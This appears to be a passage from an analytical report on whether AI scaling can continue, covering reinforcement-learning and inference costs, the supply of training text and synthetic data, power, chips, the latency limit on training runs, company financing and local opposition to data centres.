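Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's reasoning but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The o1 charts have few points to fit, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axes. Results also depend on the training method. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of its costs, and it has since had time to find better methods and more varied tasks. Epoch AI also points out that RL lets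 models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, so for those tasks the gain from RL can't be converted into an equivalent amount of longer thinking.

### Is the one-off gain used up?

Some evidence suggests that improvements after pretraining have continued. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the pretraining loss of their base models on recent text, adjusted for tokenizer differences, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from this loss and the model's release date. At equal loss, models scored 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. The result was almost the same whether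 he measured the loss on code, web text or other material.

The 6.9 points include the effect of everything done after pretraining, not just RL. They are also an average over 18 months, which could hide a slowdown near the end. Developers of open models may have scaled up RL later than OpenAI did. If so, some of the gain may be the same one-off boost that OpenAI got earlier.

Anthropic's results are harder to explain that way. Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Grok 4, though it probably used less than a fifth as much training compute. If about half of Grok 4's compute went to RL, Opus 4.8 used less than 40% as much RL compute, even if nearly all of its training compute went to RL. Better tasks and training methods can evidently replace a lot of RL compute.

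The period when companies could greatly increase RL compute at little extra cost is therefore probably over, or nearly so, but RL can still be scaled further. A company that now wants ten times as much RL must make its whole training budget several times larger or find methods that get more from the same compute. If total training compute grows fivefold a year and RL keeps its share, a tenfold increase in RL takes about 17 months. OpenAI made the same increase between o1 and o3 within months. RL no longer obviously has more room to grow than pretraining, because both now compete for the same budget.

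### Why longer thinking raises scores

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If a problem has many steps that depend on one another, the model can do better by writing down intermediate results and building on them. A longer answer also gives it room to check its work and try another approach.

A developer can instead run many separate attempts and pick one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten attempts and over 99% with a hundred. This is most useful when a program can check the answers, as with code that must pass tests. Otherwise, the developer can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

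Scores often rise with the logarithm of the tokens used, probably because problems vary enormously in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems that the model solves once in ten attempts, once in a hundred, once in a thousand and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then brings roughly one more group within reach. Longer reasoning would have the same effect if the number of tokens that problems require varies in the same way. Scores stop rising when the only problems left are ones the model can't solve however long it reasons.

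Ord finds that a 100-fold increase in inference compute often raises scores from 20% to 80%, as it did for Anthropic's first reasoning model on the AIME math exam. Some models improve less, as do scores on some tests, and some level off below 80%.

### The price of a right answer

When a model's score rises with the logarithm of the tokens it uses, the cost rises exponentially with the score. For example, a hypothetical model might score 20% at 10 cents per problem and gain 30 points with every tenfold increase in spending. Going from 20% to 50% would cost another 90 cents per problem, and going from 50% to 80% would cost another $9. The average cost of each correct answer would rise from 50 cents at a score of 20% to $12.50 at 80%.

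A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every use. Ord estimates that an early reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its base model, and that most of its improvement came from this longer thinking rather than directly from reinforcement learning.

Very long contexts can also make each token require more computation. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long models take to begin an answer as the input gets longer. For two versions of GPT-5.6, the delay grew with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the wait. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the delay grew almost in proportion to the length.

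The price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. GPT-5.2 matched that score in December 2025 with only about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the cost of reaching that score still fell to about a third in eight months.

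Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Companies cut costs with better chips, shorter reasoning and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI warns that these smaller models often do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true fall in cost may be slower.

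### Can the supply of tokens keep up?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of global AI computing capacity, and assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Possible output, all Blackwell chips |
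|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second |

Longer inputs take more calculation. The system must also read its stored record of the earlier text for every new token, so memory speed becomes a bottleneck. Agents that work through large files or keep a long history of their own actions therefore use far more capacity per token than short chats do.

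Epoch AI estimates that demand at current prices is between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second and is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. If inputs are 25,000 tokens long, demand would overtake the supply from Nvidia's Blackwell chips in about five months at the top of that range and in more than three years at the bottom. Counting the rest of the world's chips might add ten months to either figure. If inputs are 128,000 tokens long, demand may already exceed supply. The demand figures are rough because they rely partly on the token use of software engineers at a few technology companies and don't account for the size of the models people use.

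Epoch AI's November figures on supply are a little more encouraging. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. Faster memory is probably one reason, since Epoch found in its May analysis that memory speed was growing faster than computing power. But 4.6-fold growth is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

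If every user wanted answers with ten times as much reasoning, and the number of requests stayed the same, capacity would have to grow at its recent rate for 18 months to meet the demand. In practice, new users also compete for that capacity. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and users to shift to smaller ones for everyday use.

A shortage would limit a company's work on a single important problem much less. The Blackwell chips could produce a billion output tokens, a huge amount of reasoning, in two seconds, even with 128,000-token inputs. Inference therefore has more room to grow than pretraining for a few valuable tasks, such as an open mathematical problem, but much less room when it is used to improve every answer for a billion people.

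### Do these gains need a better pretrained model?

The 2026 study *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess to examine how pretraining affects reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, showed them examples of written reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of how well it played after a given amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL, and the rate rose roughly in line with the number of pretraining tokens. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

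These models are tiny by current standards, but the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments also gained more from less RL. Both results fit Pachocki's view that other techniques mostly harness what a model learned in pretraining. A stronger model should gain more from RL because it solves more of the hard problems at least occasionally, and RL can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves.

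A stronger base model can also reduce the compute needed for inference. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, apparently not because of RL. A problem that once needed thousands of tokens may then need only a few.

A new base model therefore lets RL and longer thinking achieve more. In *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, the news site The Decoder suggests that GPT-5.5 could be the foundation for a new series of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for o1 and o3. Progress would continue without new base models, but probably more slowly. Ivanov estimates that open models improve at 52% of the full pace at a fixed pretraining loss, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He doesn't know whether the same would be true of the leading companies' private models, particularly if those companies could no longer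 improve pretraining and instead put all their effort into RL and inference.

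## Is there enough data for larger models?

A better base model gains more from RL and longer thinking, but pretraining one takes more text as well as more compute. Under the 2022 scaling law, the number of training tokens should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, developers need more than twice as much text each year. The supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to the figure used in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If both trends continue, developers will run out of new text, and the usual way of training larger models will stop working however many chips they have.

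### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate of the available text comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, it estimates that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It also estimates that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of web text without much loss of performance, and that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. These two adjustments roughly cancel out, which leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

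The largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected that training sets would grow as large as the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with a training run of about 5e28 FLOP. They would reach that size about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to serve. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but that would delay the limit by only a year and a half, and using them would badly violate people's privacy.

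*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites the first version of the paper for the estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revision gives later dates, partly because researchers had since found that well-filtered web pages can be better training material than hand-picked sources.

The table shows how many tokens training runs of different sizes need at 20 tokens per active parameter and at the 60 that Nesov guesses for Anthropic's Opus 4 models.

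| Training run | Compute | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 60 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 models (Nesov's guess) | 7e25 FLOP | 15 trillion | 26 trillion |
| Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3e26 FLOP | 32 trillion | 55 trillion |
| Anthropic's next large run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5e27 FLOP | 71 trillion | 122 trillion |
| Projected point of exhaustion | 5e28 FLOP | 408 trillion | 707 trillion |
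| Epoch AI's 2024 projection for 2030 | 2e29 FLOP | 816 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues' percentages imply that the indexed web holds between 50 and 200 trillion tokens worth using. If Fable was trained on 60 tokens per parameter, its training set would be at the bottom of that range and close to the 58 trillion tokens that their growth rate implies for 2026. The projection therefore seems to have held up reasonably well, though this comparison relies on guesses.

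The usable share is the least certain number in the estimate. DCLM-Baseline, a popular open dataset, keeps only 2.4% of its raw text, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026). The same share of the indexed web would be 12 trillion tokens, less than Meta used for Llama 3.1. But developers can filter less strictly. In the same paper, small models learned more from one pass through unfiltered text than from 32 passes through the filtered set, and Jha and colleagues expect moderate filtering to work best. Some kinds of text are also much scarcer than others, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English.

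### Reading the same text again

The cheapest way round a shortage is to go through the text more than once. Each pass is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out what the extra passes are worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula, where U is the number of different tokens and r the number of passes after the first:

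effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15)))

Training a model on the same text four times is as useful as training it once on 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much new text, and no number of passes can be equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

This is too generous for large numbers of passes, because the formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models for up to 16 epochs and compared each one with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after roughly

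2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes, which is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 7 at 60. By then the text is worth three to four times its size, about what Villalobos and colleagues had assumed. Chai and Xiong's fit suggests that spending more compute on the same text beyond that point makes the model worse.

The largest models in these experiments had 2 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether the best number of passes would be higher or lower for frontier models. On a fixed body of text, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the amount of different text grew along with the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026) also finds that the safe number of passes rises with the size of the dataset. This helps while developers are still finding new text, but once they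 have used most of what exists, the number of useful passes will fall as models grow, as it did with the fixed body of text.

### Sparse models need more

Sparse models use less compute for each token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can process more tokens and needs more data. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025), a model that used 13% of its 6.5 billion parameters on each token processed 443 billion tokens, while one that used 9% processed 605 billion with the same compute.

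Sparse models also tolerate less repetition of their training data than dense ones. Jha and colleagues compared dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters. Repetition began to hurt the dense models at about eight passes over the data and the sparse ones at four, and by 32 passes the sparse models had lost their advantage. The damage depended on total parameters rather than active ones. This is probably because a sparse model settles early in training on which sub-network handles which tokens, so each sub-network is repeatedly trained on the same small share of the text. With enough dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 passes, but no method made repeated text as good as new text.

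The 2025 paper found that reusing data did very little harm to its sparse models. The two results are compatible, because those models had about 10 or more different tokens for each total parameter, while one of Jha and colleagues' small models had fewer than two when the damage started. The Opus 4 models fall in between, at 7.5, if Nesov's guesses are right. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, which used dense models, the harm from repetition grew slightly faster than the ratio of parameters to different tokens. If total parameters play the same role in sparse models, the sparse design that saves developers compute also uses up their text faster, because making a model eight times larger in total, with the same active size, would make repetition about nine times as harmful.

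### Spending compute to save text

Training recipes have developed around scarce compute and plentiful text. Kim and colleagues studied the opposite case, asking how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute.

With ordinary settings the best loss was 3.75, and adding passes over the text or parameters eventually made it worse. The first change was to increase weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero at each step of training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was 30 times the usual one. Larger models then kept improving, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. The second change was ensembling, or training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. With both changes, the estimated limit was 3.17. An ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match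 that, and 2.29 times as much to match the limit with weight decay alone.

Those limits assume infinitely large models and infinitely many of them. The best single model actually trained was as good as having 2.09 times as much text, and the best ensemble, of five models, was as good as having 3.75 times as much. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but one small model trained on text written by eight others kept 83% of the gain.

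They also report a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed for mathematical text, where an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained on 73 billion. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the larger run didn't get the same tuning. Smaller batches and repeated passes, without any ensembling, also closed about 60% of the gap between an ordinary run on 4 billion tokens and the run on 73 billion.

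All of this takes a great deal of compute. A model with 10 million parameters is the right size for 200 million tokens under the 20-token rule. The best single model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on the text eight times, so it used about 1,100 times the compute of an efficient run on the same text. No developer could do that with 100 trillion tokens, because the run would need more than 3e30 FLOP. The gains persisted when the team increased the text to 1.6 billion tokens, but a frontier training set is over 10,000 times larger.

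Several groups have since found smaller savings. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) hides random parts of the input during training, which helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) first train on artificial data that isn't language. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

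### Text written by models

Models can write far more than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Training models on the output of earlier models risks model collapse, in which each generation's output resembles real text less. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease. A random sample of 1,000 documents will leave it out 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample won't mention the disease in the text it generates for the next model. Over several generations, rare topics disappear and the output becomes increasingly uniform.

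*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple bell-curve model, that collapse is inevitable when each generation's output replaces the real data, but not when even 1% of the data stays real. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two results concern different failures. In the first, errors grow from one generation to the next, while in the second they stop shrinking as the dataset grows. Both proofs apply to simplified settings, and a developer who keeps all the real text and checks or reworks what the models write is in a better position.

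In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained a model on their 200 million tokens, used it to generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text combined. The new model clearly outperformed the first, although no new information had been added. It even matched the estimated limit for a single, infinitely large model with strong weight decay. Synthetic text can evidently help a model learn more from the same real text.

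A follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite each web page up to 32 times. Training with the rewrites worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain had levelled off by 32 rewrites. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting written reasoning between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.80. Some of the gain may come from knowledge the rewriting model already had, since it was trained on trillions of tokens.

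Rewritten tokens are much less useful than fresh ones. Thirty-two rewrites add about 18 tokens for every original one, and those 18 together help training only as much as half a fresh token would. Generating the rewrites also takes compute, though not a prohibitive amount. It took 19% to 27% of the total in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026).

Synthetic data is most valuable where a program can check it, which is possible for proofs and code but not for history essays. Keeping only the answers that pass a proof checker or a set of tests adds information that the model didn't have. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems purely from synthetic data.

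### Images, video and agents at work

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, but they don't think this is enough to prevent a data shortage. Epoch AI, where several of them work, was more optimistic in its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, which found that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available. After accounting for repeated use and data quality, it expected 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. It judged that power and chips would run short before data did. These token counts don't measure how much video would teach a model about a subject such as contract law.

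Records of agents at work are a newer source of data. When an agent changes a program, runs the tests and reads the error messages, the record contains facts about the world that no model made up. The volume is large. Models write 200 million tokens a second at the low end of Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of demand, or about 6,000 trillion a year, which is twelve times the indexed web. Most of that output probably repeats what models already know, and a lot of it belongs to customers, so estimating how much ordinary text it is equivalent to is much harder than for a rewritten web page.

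The next table lists the gains that researchers have expressed as an amount of text. These gains can't simply be multiplied together, because they were measured against different baselines.

| Method | Worth, as a multiple of the real text | Largest test or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 3.7× | 8.7 billion parameters (Muennighoff and colleagues) |
| Adding computer code | up to 2× | 4.2 billion parameters (Muennighoff and colleagues) |
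| Strong weight decay | 2.1× measured, 2.3× at the limit | 1.4 billion parameters (Kim and colleagues, 2025) |
| Weight decay and ensembling | 3.75× measured, 5.2× at the limit | five models of 1.4 billion (Kim and colleagues, 2025) |
| Rewriting each page | 1.5× to 1.8× | 300 million parameters (Kim and colleagues, 2026) |
| Images, video and audio | about 3× | estimate (Epoch AI) |

### A ceiling on one recipe

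Frontier developers have been short of data for some time. In a 2025 video about GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said that they were now limited by data in at least some respects, whereas compute had limited their earlier models. They expected to progress by accumulating data-efficiency gains of 10% or 20% each. Jha and colleagues now call repeating training data standard practice. Anthropic's chief science officer says synthetic data is one of the main uses of the company's compute. Microsoft AI has chosen not to train on text from other companies' models because it thinks abilities copied this way are harder to steer.

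So far none of this has stopped base models from improving. The losses that Pachocki and Kaplan published were still falling in 2026. Those losses are for code, which may be a favourable case because programs can generate and check more of it. But they are still strong evidence that a general shortage of text has not already put a stop to pretraining.

Developers may be paying for more data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) argues that recent progress comes from enormous amounts of high-quality data made for particular tasks, rather than from models learning more from each example. If that's right, data is a growing expense, and it will be greatest in subjects where only experts can write or check the examples.

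If developers train on new human text only once, the supply of text does limit scaling, and the largest models may be near that limit now. Repeating the text probably postpones the limit to the end of the decade. After that, further scaling will depend on methods that learn more from each token. Because the need for tokens grows with the square root of compute, a method worth five times the text supports 25 times the compute, which is only two years of growth at the historical rate. To keep compute growing fivefold a year on a fixed stock of text, developers would have to more than double what they get from each token every year. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the first doubling or two are possible with much more compute, but nobody has publicly shown that the methods work at the size of a frontier model.

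## How soon could chips, power, money or policy stop the growth?

Developers can reuse text or have models write more of it, but every extra FLOP requires a chip and electricity. In 2024, Epoch AI studied the supply of these inputs and concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run would reach that size by then if training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, and it would be as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

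| Constraint | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, median 9e29 |
| Latency (delays in moving data) | | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. To allow for competition, Epoch assumed in its power and chip estimates that one company could put only 10% to 40% of the supply into a single run. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips.

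### Power

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW for 72 days. A run of 2e29 FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or 6 GW. If it had to finish in 72 days, it would need about 17 GW.

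Developers can spread all this power across several sites, which have to combine their results only once per training step. Epoch calculated that doing this around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would take 0.11 seconds. A 300-day training run would therefore have time for 240 million steps, more than enough for 2e29 FLOP.

Power has since grown faster than the study assumed. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The 2024 study's best guess was that the American company with the most power could put 8 GW into one training run by 2030. If OpenAI's forecast is right, it will have at least that much across all its data centres about three years earlier.

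Individual sites are growing quickly too. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts of power and contained $7 billion of hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the record keeps doubling at that rate from Colossus's 300 megawatts, in the summer of 2028 it will pass 5 gigawatts, the most Epoch expected any campus to have in 2030.

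Delays in the electricity grid could still break this trend, but a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford to generate its own electricity, at least until demand reaches roughly 100 GW. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years to build, connecting a new power plant to the grid takes about five years, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, however, and Epoch estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips.

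### Chips

A run of 2e29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025. The computing power they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the total grows at that 2.5-fold rate, it will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027.

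The 2024 study projected that two manufacturing steps would limit supply: making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and packaging, which joins the two. It also projected that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year. If chips improve at that rate, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power requires about 74% more chips each year, which is within the projected range.

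The largest single sites have grown faster than the total. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Because of errors in the data, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The record holder is Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX (xAI's parent company) and has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s around the start of 2028, which would bring the record back to its trend.

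Colossus 2 could do nearly 6e27 operations in 90 days with 8-bit arithmetic at a third of its top speed, more than ten times as many as the largest known training run used. It could finish a run of 1e26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, in under two days. That run would take twice as long with 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch warns that a company may not use a whole data centre as one training cluster, but even a quarter of this site would be enough to break the record. Developers could train larger models today. They keep runs smaller because they also need chips for customers and experiments, and because better methods let them improve models more cheaply.

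### The latency wall

Even with unlimited chips and power, a developer couldn't finish an arbitrarily large training run in a few months. In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text and the training program adjusts the model's parameters. The next step uses the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin until the previous step is done.

The work within each step is also sequential. The text passes through the model's layers one after another, and the corrections then pass through them in reverse. In a very large model, many chips share the work of each layer and must exchange results before continuing. Each exchange takes a few millionths of a second, however fast the chips calculate.

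Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works out the limit for a model with 120 layers. Each layer needs two exchanges on the way forward and two on the way back, which makes 480 per step. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months has room for about 1.8 billion steps. If each step processes 4 million tokens, the model can train on about 7,300 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, which would take roughly 2e31 FLOP to train. In general,

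largest model = (length of run × tokens per step) / (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

where 80 is the four exchanges per layer times the 20 tokens per parameter. Compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a run that lasted twice as long could use four times as much compute. In practice runs rarely exceed six months, because newer chips and methods would make the model obsolete by the time it was finished.

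Training becomes less efficient long before this limit, starting at around 2e28 FLOP for a three-month run. To use more chips, a developer has to split the calculations into smaller pieces. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. If d shrinks to a tenth, the arithmetic falls a thousandfold but the data movement falls only a hundredfold. Eventually the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating. A developer can still go past 2e28 FLOP, but pays for chips that are idle much of the time.

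Faster chips don't solve this by themselves. The H100 reaches the point of falling efficiency sooner than the older A100, because its arithmetic improved more than its connections. The best remedy is probably to process more text per step, so that training takes fewer, larger steps. Beyond a certain batch size, extra text in a step adds little, but that size seems to increase as training sets grow. Using one published estimate of how fast it increases, Epoch found that efficiency would hold up until about 3e30 FLOP, which would put the problem well beyond 2030.

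### How many years of growth are left?

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would be 2,000 times as large as one of 1e26 and 400 times as large as Grok 4's 5e26. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 2,000-fold increase takes ln(2,000) / ln(4), or about 5.5 years. The table compares this rate with 2.5-fold yearly growth, the recent pace for new chip capacity.

| Size of run | From 1e26, at 4× a year | From 1e26, at 2.5× | From 5e26, at 4× | From 5e26, at 2.5× |
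|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e28 FLOP (efficiency falls) | 3.8 years | 5.8 years | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 2e29 FLOP (Epoch's figure for 2030) | 5.5 years | 8.3 years | 4.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 2e31 FLOP (latency wall) | 8.8 years | 13.3 years | 7.6 years | 11.6 years |

A developer that starts at 1e26 FLOP in December 2026 would reach 2e29 FLOP in mid-2032 at the faster growth rate and in 2035 at the slower one. Both dates are later than the 2030 date in Epoch's study because the largest runs have grown little since 2025.

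The table shows how long steady growth would take, but a developer with spare chips could skip several years of that growth. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if that number grows only 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 60 million in late 2029, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would need a third of that capacity. So the 2024 study's main conclusion still looks right, although developers may choose not to do such a run by then.

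### Can revenue pay for the next tenfold increase?

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), citing the company's securities filing, reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, so compute and infrastructure took almost 60% of revenue. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

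At fourfold annual growth, the next tenfold increase in compute would take 20 months. AI chips have historically given about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 / 1.3). Revenue would have to grow as fast, or about 33% a quarter, to keep compute from taking an even larger share of it. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If revenue growth slows much more, revenue from customers will no longer be enough to pay for compute growth at this pace.

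OpenAI has less room. It took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Its revenue is growing at nearly the required rate, but it spends about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

Winning customers doesn't automatically fix this, since serving them takes compute too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, paying customers run into usage limits and outages, as Anthropic's did. A company short of cash can move chips from research to customers, but then it has fewer for training.

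Lenders have so far been willing to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

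This evidence comes from a boom, though. Broadcom, and Google, which backs some of the data centre loans, both profit from selling AI hardware, so a slump in AI could hurt them at the same time as Anthropic, just when lenders needed their guarantees. The largest buyers may also soon need reserves or outside funding to cover their spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year.

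Contrary to Epoch, The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey demand projection that implies almost $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Spread over four years, that would be about $1.75 trillion a year, an enormous but conceivable sum that is less than twice the 2026 rate.

Fourfold growth a year is harder to finance. Epoch AI expects the cluster for the largest run of 2030 to cost about $200 billion. A cluster with ten times as much compute 20 months later would cost about $1.3 trillion, after allowing for better chips. One company's cluster would then cost more than the world's spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

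### Brakes that people choose

Voters can refuse to host data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures, by CNBC's count. Nearly all the results went against the industry, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. A developer that loses one site can build elsewhere, including abroad. OpenAI, for example, plans a site in the United Arab Emirates with 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. But a site that already has permits and a large grid connection is hard to replace, so local votes will probably delay some projects and make them more expensive. To limit training worldwide, opponents would need national laws in several countries.

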